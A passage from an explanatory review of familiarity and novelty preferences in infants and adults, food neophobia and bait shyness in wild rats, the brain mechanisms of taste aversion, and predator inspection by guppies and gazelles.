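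Most of these experiments compared group averages, which can hide what individuals do. In 2000, Roder, Bushnell and Sasseville instead followed individual 4.5-month-old infants through a series of trials, each of which paired the same familiar stimulus with a different new one. The infants' preferences shifted from the familiar to the new as they saw more of the familiar stimulus.

In *Familiarity and novelty preferences in infant recognition memory*, Rose, Gottfried and colleagues (1982) tested 84 infants aged 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5 months to see whether a preference for familiar shapes gives way to a preference for new ones. Hunter and Ames drew on this work when they built their model, so it isn't an independent test of that model.

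In *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts*, Raz, Cao and colleagues (2023) note that studies measuring familiarity preferences tend to be old and small, with little or no data available. They ran two experiments and registered their analyses in advance. In the first, 64 children aged 3 to 5 looked at animated creatures on a laptop and pressed a key whenever they wanted to move on. After seeing a creature once, they looked about 50% longer at a different creature than at the same one. The model predicts the opposite if one viewing leaves encoding incomplete, but preschoolers may fully encode a creature in one viewing.

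The second experiment tested 66 infants aged 7 to 10 months over video calls. Each infant saw an animated animal between zero and nine times, for about 3 seconds each time, and then saw either the same animal or a new one until the infant looked away. The infants' preference for the new animal grew with exposure to the first one, and Raz and colleagues found no preference for the familiar animal after few exposures.

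However, this experiment may have missed the period in which infants prefer the familiar. In the 1997 study, younger infants had already switched after 10 seconds. The only exposure shorter than 5 seconds that Raz and colleagues used was a single viewing, and only 35 infants were in the group that received it. After it, each of them had at most one test with the same animal and one with a new animal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that brief exposure doesn't generally produce a strong familiarity preference, but weak evidence against a short-lived one.

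Besides age, exposure and difficulty, an infant's state can affect its preference, as Hebb's theory of an optimal level of arousal would suggest. Feeding can change which stimulus very young infants prefer, even when extra exposure doesn't explain the change. By 4 months, infants prefer the new stimulus whether or not they have just eaten.

### A model that fits every result

The main objection to the model is that it can fit almost any result. If infants prefer the new stimulus, they have finished encoding the old one. If they prefer the old stimulus, they haven't finished. If they show no preference, they must be at the switching point, or perhaps only half of them have passed it. Raz and colleagues point out that the model has no formal criterion for how complete encoding is, so researchers often infer this from the same preference they want to explain.

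They give the example of a 2009 study by Johnson and colleagues on whether infants learn simple rules. Eight-month-olds preferred novelty in one condition, 11-month-olds preferred familiarity in three, and infants showed no significant preference in the other four. Under the model, older infants should prefer novelty before younger ones do. Johnson and colleagues suggested afterwards that some rules were more complex and that older infants encoded information faster. This may be true, but a similar combination of explanations could have explained the opposite pattern.

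Researchers can answer the objection by committing to a prediction before they collect the data. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) did this in 30 laboratories. It repeated a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, in which infants heard syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti" for two minutes, and then heard new syllables in the same pattern or in a different one, such as "wo fe wo". In the original experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the different pattern. A later meta-analysis of 91 studies found a much smaller average novelty preference of 0.25 standard deviations, and some of the studies found large preferences for the familiar pattern.

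Visser and colleagues predicted a novelty preference that would grow with age. Their 650 infants, mostly between 5 and 12 months old, showed no preference on average. The data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one, although this ratio depends on which effects the analysis assumed were plausible. Older infants' preferences did not differ from those of younger ones. This counts against a possible defence of Hunter and Ames, that younger infants preferred the familiar pattern and older ones the new pattern, so that the two cancelled out. One laboratory mistakenly played the syllables for four minutes, which should have pushed its infants towards novelty. They showed no significant preference either, but this is weak evidence because there were only 31 of them.

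*Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?* reports a similar result for 74 infants tested twice. Their average novelty preference was 49.9% the first time and 50.6% the second. These results don't refute the Hunter and Ames model, because infants who never learned the pattern would have no reason to prefer either kind of sound. But they do make it harder to use the model to defend the claim that the infants learned the pattern.

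Experiments on how infants pick out words from continuous speech have also produced mixed evidence. *ManyBabies 5*, a research plan by an international team, lists Bergmann and Cristia's meta-analysis of these experiments among the work that found only limited evidence for the switch.

The plan describes a much larger test of the model itself, with at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Each infant looks at a picture for a total of 5, 10 or 15 seconds, and then sees it next to a new one for two periods of 5 seconds. The pictures are fractals and imaginary creatures, each in a simple and a complex version. The team predicts that novelty preference will be stronger after longer familiarisation, in older infants and for simpler pictures. They will treat a significant result in the opposite direction as evidence against the model, and a non-significant result as inconclusive.

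These predictions are easier to refute because they concern changes in preference, which can be tested without knowing beforehand how much an infant has encoded. But they don't require a familiarity preference. If infants looked at the new picture 52% of the time after 5 seconds of familiarisation and 60% after 15, the first prediction would succeed even though no group preferred the familiar picture. The prediction could also fail even if the model is right. In the worked example, the baby starts with no preference and then comes to prefer the detailed pattern, so its novelty preference falls before it rises, which a test for a steady increase could miss.

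The results of *ManyBabies 5* do not seem to have been published yet. The team planned to finish collecting data in June 2024, but McMillan and colleagues described the project as under way in June 2026. Lancaster University's project page lists August 2026 as the end date for the university's part.

### Mere exposure in adults

Adults can report which things they like, which removes some of the uncertainty of inferring preference from looking. Robert Zajonc, the psychologist who named the mere-exposure effect in 1968, argued that familiarity increases liking even if nothing pleasant accompanies the exposure. Researchers have since found the effect with drawings, photographs, music, real and invented words, and written characters.

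Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered the twenty years of research after Zajonc's paper and found that the effect was stronger for complex stimuli than for simple ones. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles. On average, liking rose with exposure at first, but the curve bent downwards, which they interpreted as an inverted U. People may therefore tire of something they have come to like.

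Simonsohn's warning about quadratics applies here. Suppose the equation fitted to an experiment gives the increase in liking after *n* exposures as 0.2*n* − 0.005*n*². This increase peaks at 20 exposures and is back to zero at 40. If the experiment stopped at 15, however, liking was still rising when it ended, and the equation predicts a fall that nobody observed.

Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for visual stimuli but not for sounds. This seems to conflict with Chmiel and Schubert's review of music, but the review's looser criterion for an inverted U may explain much of the disagreement.

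### Familiar faces and new landscapes

Whether repetition increases liking also depends on what people are looking at. In *Roles of familiarity and novelty in visual preference judgments are segregated* (2010), Park, Shimojo and Shimojo repeatedly asked adults to choose between two pictures of the same kind, one they had seen before and one new. People mostly preferred familiar faces but new natural scenes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2019) describe the result as liking that increases with repetition for faces and decreases for scenes.

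Neither the Hunter and Ames model nor mere exposure predicts this difference by itself. Without an independent measure of encoding, saying that people take longer to encode a face than a landscape only explains the result after the fact, which is also the problem with infants. The participants also judged the pictures throughout the experiment, and choosing repeatedly may have affected their preferences. Zheng, Shimojo and Shimojo (2025) add that preferences for the familiar and the new vary between individuals as well as between categories.

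The preference for familiar faces is also somewhat uncertain. The Psychologist reports on a team that looked for a mere-exposure effect with faces and found none. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike somebody based on a face alone. Such reluctance would affect ratings more than choices between two faces, so both results could be correct.

### Caution, ease and learning

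One explanation for the mere exposure effect is that neophobia wears off, with people starting out slightly wary of anything new and becoming less so each time they encounter it and nothing bad happens. This makes good sense for an unfamiliar food or person, but less for an abstract drawing. It also doesn't explain why liking should later fall, since a person who is no longer wary should stay comfortable.

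Another explanation is that people process a familiar stimulus more easily and experience the ease as liking. This applies to harmless drawings as well as strangers, but it too needs something extra, such as boredom, to explain why liking falls. Both explanations make liking depend on how often a person has seen the stimulus, but the meta-analyses found that exposure has a larger effect when people see many different stimuli mixed together than when they see one repeatedly.

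The third explanation is that people like a stimulus while they are learning about it and lose interest when they have finished. This predicts both the rise and the fall in liking, and it fits Bornstein's finding about complex stimuli, because they take longer to learn. But it needs a reason why people would prefer a half-learned stimulus to a completely new one, which offers more to learn. Raz and colleagues describe a model in which the learner always seeks the most information and never prefers the familiar. They also describe a model by Karni and colleagues in which the learner does prefer the familiar, because the model includes how often the learner will need the information as well as how much there is to gain.

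Usefulness might also help explain why familiarity affects liking for faces and landscapes differently. *A functional explanation for the effects of visual exposure on preference* (2008) suggests that liking for a kind of object is the brain's estimate of the benefit of acting to obtain it. People often deal with the same person again, while a view they have already seen may have little more to offer. This is plausible, but to predict preferences for animals or buildings, for example, one would first have to estimate their usefulness.

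Experiments could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. An experimenter might show people unfamiliar symbols and tell half the participants to expect a mild electric shock at some point. If exposure works by reducing caution, it should increase liking most in people who started out wary, and following a particular symbol with a shock should undo the benefit for that symbol. If ease of processing matters, printing a symbol more clearly should make people like it more at first sight. To test the learning explanation, the experimenter could check how well people remember each symbol as the exposures continue. Liking should peak when their memory stops improving, and adding a new detail to a fully learned symbol should revive their interest.

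## How rats test new food and avoid poison

Unfamiliar food may be poisonous, and rats cannot vomit up what they have swallowed. Wild brown rats (*Rattus norvegicus*), the common rats of towns and farms, usually limit the risk by eating very little of a new food and then waiting.

If somebody leaves a tray of poisoned grain near a burrow, the rats react to the tray before they react to the grain, and several days may pass before any of them touches it. Wild rats have stopped at the entrance to a shed merely because a small piece of wood had appeared between it and their usual feeding place. Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, describe how a rat that finally comes close stretches its neck towards the food, feels it with its whiskers and sniffs. The rat then takes a small sample and moves away. If it stays well,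 it eats more on later visits.

If the rat falls ill, it may never eat the food again. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* reports that rats become averse to foods that make them ill within six hours. *Action of dicoumarol on laboratory and wild rats*, by Armour and Barnett, describes how this aversion affects poisoning campaigns. The poison soon makes the rats stop feeding, and those that recover often refuse the bait entirely. Rzoska studied this refusal, known as bait shyness, in the early 1950s.

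Rats can also take days to accept harmless food. In *Experiments on the food preferences of wild rats (Rattus norvegicus Berkenhout)*, Barnett and Spencer offered whole wheat and wholemeal to wild rats that had never eaten wholemeal. The rats came to prefer the wholemeal only after several days, so their first choices were a poor guide to their tastes.

### Why a small first meal helps

A small sample can warn a rat off poisoned food only if it contains enough poison to make the rat ill but not enough to kill it. As an invented example, suppose each gram of bait contains 1 mg of poison, 0.3 mg makes a rat noticeably ill and 3 mg kills it.

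| First meal | Poison eaten | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 0.1 mg | no symptoms, so no warning |
| 0.5 g | 0.5 mg | illness, recovery and refusal of the bait |
| 10 g (a full meal) | 10 mg | death, from over three times the lethal dose |

Even the rat that starts with 0.1 g is fairly safe if it increases its meals gradually. If it doubles the amount each time, its third meal is 0.4 g, which makes it ill. By then it has eaten 0.7 mg of poison in total, less than a quarter of the lethal dose.

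A small enough sample of poisoned food at worst makes a rat ill, even if a full meal would kill it. In the earlier example of a rat with 30 days of food, sampling therefore raises from 2.9% to 75% the highest chance of poison at which eating is worth the risk.

The method fails if the poison is so concentrated that the sample kills the rat, or if the rat feels no symptoms until it has eaten several larger meals.

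### Three reasons to refuse a bait

A rat may leave bait alone because it avoids the container, is reluctant to eat an unfamiliar food, or has learned that the food makes it ill. Researchers have called the first two neophobia, although they are different behaviours.

| | Avoidance of new objects | Reluctance to eat new food | Bait shyness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | an object where there was none before | an unfamiliar flavour or smell | illness after eating |
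| Requires earlier illness | no | no | yes |
| Typical behaviour | stays away from the place | approaches but eats little | refuses the food |
| What reduces it | time with the object | harmless meals | later meals without illness |

Chitty and his coworkers called rats' avoidance of new objects the "new object reaction", and Barnett renamed it neophobia in 1958. Wallace and Barnett suggest that it became confused with the response to new food because Barnett and others sometimes measured it by how much less rats ate when a new object was near their food. But in tests of new flavours, rats usually eat an appreciable amount, so the novelty does not keep them away.

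Wallace and Barnett found that black rats hesitate at an object put in an empty place, but not at one that replaces a familiar object. This casts doubt on several earlier experiments in which rats ate less from a new container. The rats in those experiments had food or water for only a short period each day, and the place where the container stood had been empty for almost 24 hours when the experimenters put in what they thought was a replacement. The rats may have been avoiding an object in an empty place, whatever it looked like. Wallace and Barnett add that changing an object might suppress feeding without affecting whether a rat approaches.

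This distinction matters when rats refuse bait. Stryjek and Modlinska found that bait stations caused neophobia in wild rats but bait trays did not. Changing the bait's flavour will not help if the rats are avoiding the station, and rats that the bait has already made ill will still refuse it in a familiar station.

### Linking illness to an earlier meal

Bait shyness comes from a kind of learning that psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. According to *Taste Processing*, a review of animal studies, vertebrates and some invertebrates can learn this way. The aversion extends to similar tastes, and it can fade if the animal eats the food again without falling ill.

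In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologist John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also produced a flash and a click. Rats that became ill afterwards avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, while rats that received electric shocks did the reverse. The rats could detect all these signals, but they associated illness mainly with taste and shock mainly with sights and sounds. This makes sense for an animal whose food can poison it, because something it ate is a more likely cause of illness than something it saw or heard.

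Carter (2025) notes in a commentary that many other forms of learning require two events to occur close together, whereas an animal can connect a flavour with illness that begins minutes to hours later. It can learn this connection from a single meal. In reinforcement learning terms, the illness is a large negative prediction error, and the animal has to work out which earlier event caused it, which is called the credit-assignment problem. A rat may have walked through several places and met several other rats since it ate, but its tendency to associate illness with tastes rules out most of these candidates.

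Rats also learn aversions to new flavours much more easily than to familiar ones. James Kalat and Paul Rozin explained this in 1973 with the theory of learned safety, which proposes that a rat first treats a new food as possibly dangerous and gradually reclassifies it as probably safe if nothing bad happens. On this view, a longer delay between eating and illness weakens the aversion because the rat has had more time to learn that the food is safe. The rival theory was that the rat's memory of the taste fades.

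Kalat and Rozin tested the two theories by giving some rats the same new drink twice, four hours and half an hour before making them ill. If fading memory were the problem, the second drink should have refreshed the memory, and these rats should have learned as strong an aversion as rats that drank only half an hour before the illness. Instead, their aversion was weaker, like that of rats that drank only four hours before, because the earlier drink had made them less likely to associate the flavour with the illness.

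This is good evidence that fading memory is not the whole explanation. It is less clear that the rats learned the drink was safe. They might only have learned that nothing in particular followed it, or the drink might have been less noticeable the second time because it was no longer new. In all three cases, a rat is poorly protected when a food it has eaten safely for weeks becomes poisonous.

### How the mouse brain connects flavour and illness

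For *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025), Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid. Some mice had never tasted it, and others had drunk it on four earlier days. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Two days after that, the mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, but the others still preferred it to water.

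Zimmerman and colleagues then looked for brain regions that responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one. Parts of the amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats and rewards, did so while the mice drank, while they were ill and when they tasted the flavour again days later. In one part, the central amygdala, the new flavour activated 34% of the nerve cells, compared with 17% for the familiar flavour and 11% for water.

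To find out how the brain links a flavour to later illness, researchers recorded from the same cells in mice throughout the experiment. The cells that respond to the flavour might stay active until the animal feels ill, the illness might reactivate them, or it might activate different cells that later become part of the memory. Almost all the cells became less active after the mice stopped drinking, so continuous activity could not explain the link. When the researchers stimulated hindbrain cells that normally signal illness, the flavour cells became active again, while cells that preferred water responded only slightly. Lithium chloride had a similar effect. At the later test, the flavour cells that the illness signal had activated most strongly responded more to the flavour than they had before.

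The illness signal helps cause the learning. Stimulating the hindbrain cells half an hour after a new drink produced an aversion without lithium chloride, and destroying those cells impaired learning from real illness. When no illness followed, the amygdala's response to the flavour weakened until it resembled the response to water. This could be part of how the brain produces learned safety. Artificially activating the lateral septum, a region that responded strongly to the familiar flavour, prevented mice from learning an aversion to a new one.

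Something must mark the flavour cells during the gap so that illness reactivates them and not their neighbours. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, strongly increased the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A in the central amygdala. The increase lasted tens of seconds, so its effects on the cells would have to last much longer. In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) propose that the chemical messenger acetylcholine also contributes. Mice release it in the central amygdala both when they drink something new and when they feel ill, and it made cells there more responsive in brain slices.

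These experiments don't show how the brain chooses which of several new foods to blame for an illness. Zimmerman and colleagues' mice tasted only one new flavour, and they fell ill after half an hour, not several hours. A rat could make the choice easier by trying new foods one at a time. Many writers have claimed that rats do this, but there is little evidence for it. The experiment they cite most often, which Rozin published in 1969, used ten vitamin-deficient laboratory rats.

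### How poisoners get around the rat's caution

Harmless meals make a food acceptable to rats, so people can poison them by pre-baiting, which means putting out unpoisoned bait until the rats eat it freely and then adding the poison. *Some laboratory observations on the toxicity and acceptability of norbormide* describes a version in which wild rats ate a mixture of maize meal, oats, sugar and corn oil for three days and then received the same food with 0.5% poison for four days. In the earlier example, a rat that has learned to take 10 g meals of the bait will eat over three times the lethal dose at its first poisoned meal.

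Pre-baiting reduces all three kinds of refusal. The container becomes familiar, the rats eat more of the food, and those that survive the poison may be less likely to blame the food. Armour and Barnett add that a second round with a different food and poison can deal with the few survivors that become bait-shy. They also report that local health authorities often found this programme too elaborate to carry out on a large scale, which made a poison that did not cause shyness more attractive.

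Anticoagulants such as warfarin prevent blood from clotting. The rat eventually bleeds to death internally, but it feels little at first. Suppose a rat eats 0.5 g of bait on the first day, then 2 g, 5 g and 10 g, and symptoms begin only after the fourth meal. By then it has eaten 17.5 g. Each increase was sensible given what the rat had experienced, but a rat that waits only a few hours after eating cannot detect a poison that takes days to act.

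PCT's *Taking the Bait* (1999), an article in a pest-control magazine, recommends either a delayed poison of this kind or a very appetising bait containing a fast poison, such as zinc phosphide, so that the first meal is lethal. Both methods can fail. A cautious rat may eat too little of the fast poison. *Chemostimuli for guanylyl cyclase-D-expressing olfactory sensory neurons promote the acquisition of preferences* notes that rodents must eat some poisons repeatedly over several days, and may stop if the first meal makes them ill.

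The aversion can last for months. Morgan, Morriss and Hickling (1996) gave 131 captured brushtail possums in New Zealand small, non-lethal baits containing the poison 1080, and offered them a lethal amount two days later. Most refused it, and larger first doses seemed to make refusal more common. Most of the survivors tested again after three months were still shy of the bait. Changing the flavour from cinnamon to orange did not overcome this shyness, and neither did changing the poison. When the researchers changed the flavour and also used carrot as the bait, most of the shy possums ate a lethal amount. They had apparently learned to avoid a combination of features, and one familiar feature was enough to put them off.

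Rats also learn what to eat from one another. Bennett Galef and his colleagues showed in the 1980s that rats come to prefer foods they have smelled on another rat's breath. PCT's *Bait Station Reactions* describes how young rats become familiar with the smells of their family's food in the nest, and may later feed in the same places as other rats. These cues can give a rat some evidence that a food is safe, because another rat has eaten it and survived.

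This evidence is misleading when the poison is slow, since a rat that has eaten a lethal amount may still seem healthy. *Chemostimuli* found that odour signals of the kind rodents use to learn about food from one another can lead them to prefer food containing warfarin. Rats seem worse at learning from one another what to avoid. Galef, Wigmore and Kennett looked for socially learned taste aversions in 1983 and found none.

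### Rats that show little fear of new things

Some wild rats are less cautious. Modlinska and Stryjek studied about 50 free-living rats on a farm outside Warsaw, where nobody had tried to control them for four years. The rats ate stored crops, horse feed, dog food and compost, and people often moved the hay and furniture around them. The experimenters put 15 familiar food pellets in one compartment of a box and 15 pellets coated with a new spice, such as cocoa or curry, in the other. They repeated this for five days with each of five spices.

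On the first day with a new spice, the rats took longer to pick up the spiced pellets and more often sniffed them and left. By the third day, they picked up the pellets as quickly as before. They took all the spiced pellets on 23 of the 25 days. Modlinska and Stryjek conclude that the rats noticed the change and investigated it but did not show food neophobia, because they did not sample the food first or pause between early and later pellets.

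However, the rats carried every pellet out of the box before eating it, so the cameras could not record whether they nibbled one in the burrow and then waited. The pellets were also familiar food with a new coating, and the researchers could not tell individual rats apart. The experiment shows that these rats soon collected new-smelling food, but not how cautiously they ate it.

Experiments in Tokyo avoid some of these problems by testing rats individually with objects. In *Novel objects elicit greater activation in the basolateral complex of the amygdala*, Koizumi, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2019) compared five rats trapped in a city park with six laboratory Wistar rats. They placed two plastic dolls at one end of each rat's home cage. The park rats then spent less time at that end than before, while the laboratory rats spent more.

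In *Existence of wild brown rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, Koizumi, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with five rats from the Tsukiji wholesale market and five laboratory rats. The laboratory rats again approached the dolls, but the dolls had no detectable effect on where the market rats spent their time. With only five market rats, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect, but these rats clearly behaved differently from the laboratory rats.

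The brain results complicate the usual view of the amygdala as a centre of fear. Its basolateral part was more active in park rats, and less active in market rats, than in laboratory rats. If this activity reflected only fear, the laboratory rats should have been more frightened than the market rats, yet the laboratory rats approached the dolls. Koizumi and colleagues note that this region also has cells that respond to pleasant things. They suggest that park rats have a strong drive to avoid and a weak one to approach, laboratory rats the reverse, and market rats weak drives of both kinds. This fits the two-drive view of neophobia better than a single scale of fear, though the researchers never tested park and market rats in the same experiment.

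### Changeable habitats, selection and upbringing

Modlinska and Stryjek suspect that a constantly changing habitat makes rats less neophobic. Rats that meet new foods every week without harm may get used to novelty, and those that hesitate in a large colony may lose food to competitors. Earlier reports that rats on landfill sites show little food neophobia support this. But the Warsaw rats had also lived without poison for four years, so either the changes or the lack of danger could explain their behaviour. Rats that had lived on an isolated island for over a century showed no neophobia towards bait either, and they had presumably experienced fewer changes than rats on a landfill.

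The other explanation is that people have bred cautious rats by killing the bold ones. Modlinska and Stryjek report that species without a history of poisoning do not avoid new foods, citing Cowan's 1977 comparison of three rat species among other evidence. Koizumi and colleagues apply the same argument to Tokyo. They write that health officials cull rats in parks until none seem to be left, while the market held only two culls a year, which together killed about a quarter of its rats.

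To see how fast this could work, suppose a severe cull kills 80% of 100 bold rats and 40% of 100 wary ones. That leaves 20 bold and 60 wary rats, so the wary share rises from 50% to 75%. A second cull of the same kind raises it to 90%. A mild cull that killed only a quarter of the original rats, but still killed bold rats at twice the rate of wary ones, would raise the wary share only to about 56%. Bold rats might make up for that loss by finding more food and mates before the next cull.

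Selection can make rats warier only if wariness is at least partly inherited. Koizumi and colleagues cite studies in which descendants of wild rats remained neophobic after generations in the laboratory, and another in which regular handling did not reduce neophobia. Populations within a city can also differ genetically. In Baltimore, researchers used genes alone to match 95.3% of 277 rats to the area where they were trapped, out of 11 areas. But nobody has shown that culling caused the difference between the Tokyo rats. The animals grew up in the wild, and those from the park may have had worse experiences with unfamiliar objects.

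Laboratory rats have been selected in the opposite direction, since a rat that tolerates people and strange cages is easier to keep and breed. Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula (2012), in *Species Specific Behavioural Patterns (Digging and Swimming) and Reaction to Novel Objects*, found that Wistar rats were less neophobic than rats from a recently captured wild line, and entered traps more often. The difference between wild and laboratory rats is evidently not all genetic, because upbringing matters too. *Learning of "Wildness" by Burrow Raised Animals* describes highly inbred laboratory rats that grew up in a large tank of earth, where they could dig burrows. As adults, they fled from the slightest noise or movement, much as wild rats do, although fleeing from a noise is not the same as avoiding a new object.

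## Why prey animals approach predators to inspect them

A rat that nibbles at a new food takes a small risk to find out about a larger one. Many prey animals treat predators in a similar way. When they notice one, they approach it instead of fleeing, look at it, and then go back. Biologists call this predator inspection.

In fish, an inspection is usually short. One or a few fish leave the school, swim towards the predator, watch it and return (Budaev, 2003, *Habituation of predator inspection*). They often advance in short moves with pauses between, much as mice do when they assess a risk. *Evolution of schooling drives changes in neuroanatomy and motion characteristics* adds that an inspecting guppy swims sideways with its body arched. Some fish also avoid the "attack cone", the area in front of the predator's mouth. Magurran and Seghers studied this avoidance in guppies from Trinidad (*Population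 differences in predator recognition and attack cone avoidance in the guppy*).

Gazelles inspect in larger groups and for much longer. *The costs and benefits of predator inspection behaviour in Thomson's gazelles* (FitzGibbon, 1994) reports that groups in the Serengeti followed cheetahs for 14 minutes on average and sometimes for over an hour. Some gazelles ran to within 20 or 30 metres of a predator before turning away.

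Prey inspect predators out of more than curiosity about something new. In the first few minutes, groups of guppies swam closer to a model predator than to a harmless new object. In *Predator inspection behaviour in three-spined sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)*, Walling, Dawnay and colleagues compared fish from 16 ponds, some of which contained perch. Sticklebacks that lived with perch inspected model predators much more than the others did, and only they inspected more as the models became more realistic.

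Novelty can still affect inspection. *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, a 2023 field study, measures neophobia by how long guppies take to inspect an unfamiliar model predator. But as with the stuffed hawk, a slow guppy may be reacting to the model's newness or to its resemblance to a predator.

### What an inspector could gain

Prey cannot always tell whether a predator is hunting, and approaching it may help them find out. A predator that has just eaten may be no threat for hours, and an animal that flees from it loses time for feeding and mating. Inspection may have several other benefits, each of which would need its own evidence.

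| Possible gain | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Learning what the animal is | Prey inspect unfamiliar animals most and lose interest once they recognise them |
| Learning whether it is hungry or about to attack | Prey behave differently after inspecting a hungry predator than after inspecting a full one |
| Warning others | Companions that could not see the predator become alert when an inspector approaches it or returns |
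| Deterring an attack | The predator leaves or attacks less because prey approached it |
| Attracting mates | Females prefer males that they have seen inspect, whatever the males look like |

In *Female mating preference for bold males in the guppy, Poecilia reticulata*, Godin and Dugatkin (1996) tested whether boldness towards predators makes males more attractive to females. Female guppies generally preferred colourful males, but after watching males near a predator they preferred the bolder ones, regardless of colour. The more colourful males also tended to be bolder and to start escaping while the predator was further away. Inspection may therefore show females that a male can approach a predator and still escape.

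### When information is worth the risk

If prey animals inspect predators to gather information, inspection is worthwhile only when the information can change what the animal does next, and when the benefit of that change outweighs the risk and effort of inspecting.

Suppose a guppy sees a large fish that may be hunting. If the guppy flees, it loses 10 units of food. If it stays and the fish is hunting, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing 1,000 units, the value of the rest of its life, for an average loss of 200 units. Inspecting the fish takes time worth 1 unit. A hunting fish also catches 2% of inspectors, so a guppy that inspects one loses another 20 units on average. For simplicity, suppose an inspection always reveals whether the fish is hunting.

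Let *p* be the chance that the fish is hunting. Without inspecting, the guppy loses an average of 200*p* units by staying or 10 by fleeing, and it should choose whichever loss is smaller. If it knew whether the fish was hunting, it would flee only from a hunting fish and lose 10*p* on average. The value of the information is the smaller loss minus 10*p*, and the guppy should inspect if this value is greater than the expected loss from inspecting, 1 + 20*p*.

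| Chance that the fish is hunting | Best choice without inspecting | Value of the information | Cost of inspecting | Worth inspecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | stay | 0.19 | 1.02 | no |
| 5% | either | 9.5 | 2 | yes |
| 10% | flee | 9 | 3 | yes |
| 90% | flee | 1 | 19 | no |

With these invented numbers, inspection is worthwhile when the chance that the fish is hunting is between about 0.6% and 30%. The information is most valuable at 5%, where staying and fleeing are equally good. At 90%, the guppy should flee without a closer look, because it would probably have to flee afterwards. The danger of approaching also matters, and at 10%, inspection would stop being worthwhile if a hunting fish caught more than 8% of inspectors.

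This calculation leaves out any effect on the predator. If approaching makes the predator give up, prey can benefit without learning anything.

### Gazelles that follow cheetahs

Between 1985 and 1987, FitzGibbon followed cheetahs by car and recorded what both the cheetahs and the gazelles did. She noted whether gazelle groups that detected a cheetah approached it or watched from a distance. She also recorded encounters between gazelles and other predators.

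| Predator | How it hunts | Groups that approached | Likelihood of hunting gazelles by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | stalks | 52% of 173 | highest |
| Wild dog | chases over long distances | 3% of 176 | second |
| Spotted hyena | chases over long distances | 0% of 38 | third |
| Lion | stalks | 39% of 52 | lowest |

The gazelles' choices depended more on how the predator hunts than on how dangerous it is by day. Cheetahs and lions rely on surprise and rarely succeed once their prey is alert, so approaching them is less risky than it looks. Once seen, they also have more reason to leave than wild dogs and hyenas, which can run down alert prey.

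Cheetahs walked an average of 483 metres between rests when gazelles followed them, and 199 metres when gazelles did not. After a failed hunt, they walked 1.86 km before trying again if gazelles had inspected them, compared with 0.85 km otherwise. These differences might arise because cheetahs that walk further attract more followers. FitzGibbon reduced this problem for the distance between rests by counting only approaches in the first five minutes of a move, but she could not rule it out for the distance between hunts.

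Inspection also alerted other gazelles. Ten minutes after the first gazelle noticed a cheetah, 99% of gazelles within a kilometre had noticed it if a group approached the cheetah, compared with 83% if the group only stared. This may help the inspectors, since a cheetah surrounded by alert gazelles is more likely to hunt elsewhere.

Information about the cheetah's hunger seems less important. Gazelles did not follow hungry cheetahs for longer than full ones, and they could have seen a cheetah's belly in much less than 14 minutes. In groups where only some gazelles approached, 63% of immature animals did so, compared with 50% of adults. The young may have more to learn, though FitzGibbon notes that they may instead be worse at judging the danger.

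FitzGibbon concludes that approaching is riskier than watching from a distance. She estimates that a cheetah kills an adult gazelle in about one of every 5,000 individual approaches, and a half-grown or adolescent gazelle in about one of every 417. But these rates come from only three deaths, one adult and two young, during 90 group inspections. No gazelle died in the groups that kept their distance. The inspectors made up about a third of the animals in these calculations, so if approaching added no risk, all three deaths would still occur among them about 4% of the time. Groups were also more likely to approach when the cheetah came near them, and its nearness could explain some of the danger.

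The gazelles did behave as if approaching were dangerous. They were more likely to approach, and went closer, when they were in large groups or when the grass was short and gave a cheetah little cover. FitzGibbon never saw a fawn take part. Inspecting also took time, which she put at less than 4.2% of daylight hours.

### Why guppy experiments disagree

Two experiments on guppies seem to conflict on how dangerous it is to inspect a predator. In 1992, Lee Dugatkin sorted guppies by how readily they inspected a predator and then left them with a smallmouth bass. After 60 hours, 40% of the timid guppies, 15% of the ordinary ones and none of the bold ones were alive, according to Nesse and Williams's book *Why We Get Sick*. In 1995, however, Godin and Davis found that a cichlid that naturally preys on guppies was less likely to attack those that inspected it.

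Both results could be correct, because the experiments measured different things. Godin and Davis measured whether a predator attacked in a particular encounter, while Dugatkin counted survivors after two and a half days. Suppose a timid guppy has 10 encounters with a predator and a 4% chance of dying in each, while a bold one has 30 encounters and a 2% chance of dying in each. The timid guppy has a 34% chance of dying overall, and the bold one 45%. Inspection would then reduce the danger of each encounter, but the fish that inspect most would still die sooner.

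Dugatkin's guppies could also have died because boldness, as a lasting trait, may lead a fish to hide less or feed in more exposed places. FitzGibbon points out that it is not clear how the extra deaths came about. Using bass as the predator may also have increased the deaths, because bass do not live in Trinidad and signals that deter a local predator might not work on them. The guppies also could not leave the tank.

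The 1995 result has a similar weakness. A guppy in good condition can escape easily, so it may be both more willing to inspect and a less attractive target. The predator might have ignored the inspectors even if they had not approached. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to control which fish approach, for example by moving them towards the predator in transparent containers.

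### The tit-for-tat dispute

When two fish inspect a predator together, each has a reason to let the other go first. *Fear of predation drives stable and differentiated social relationships in guppies* (2017) notes that fish that stay behind can learn from how the predator responds to the inspectors.

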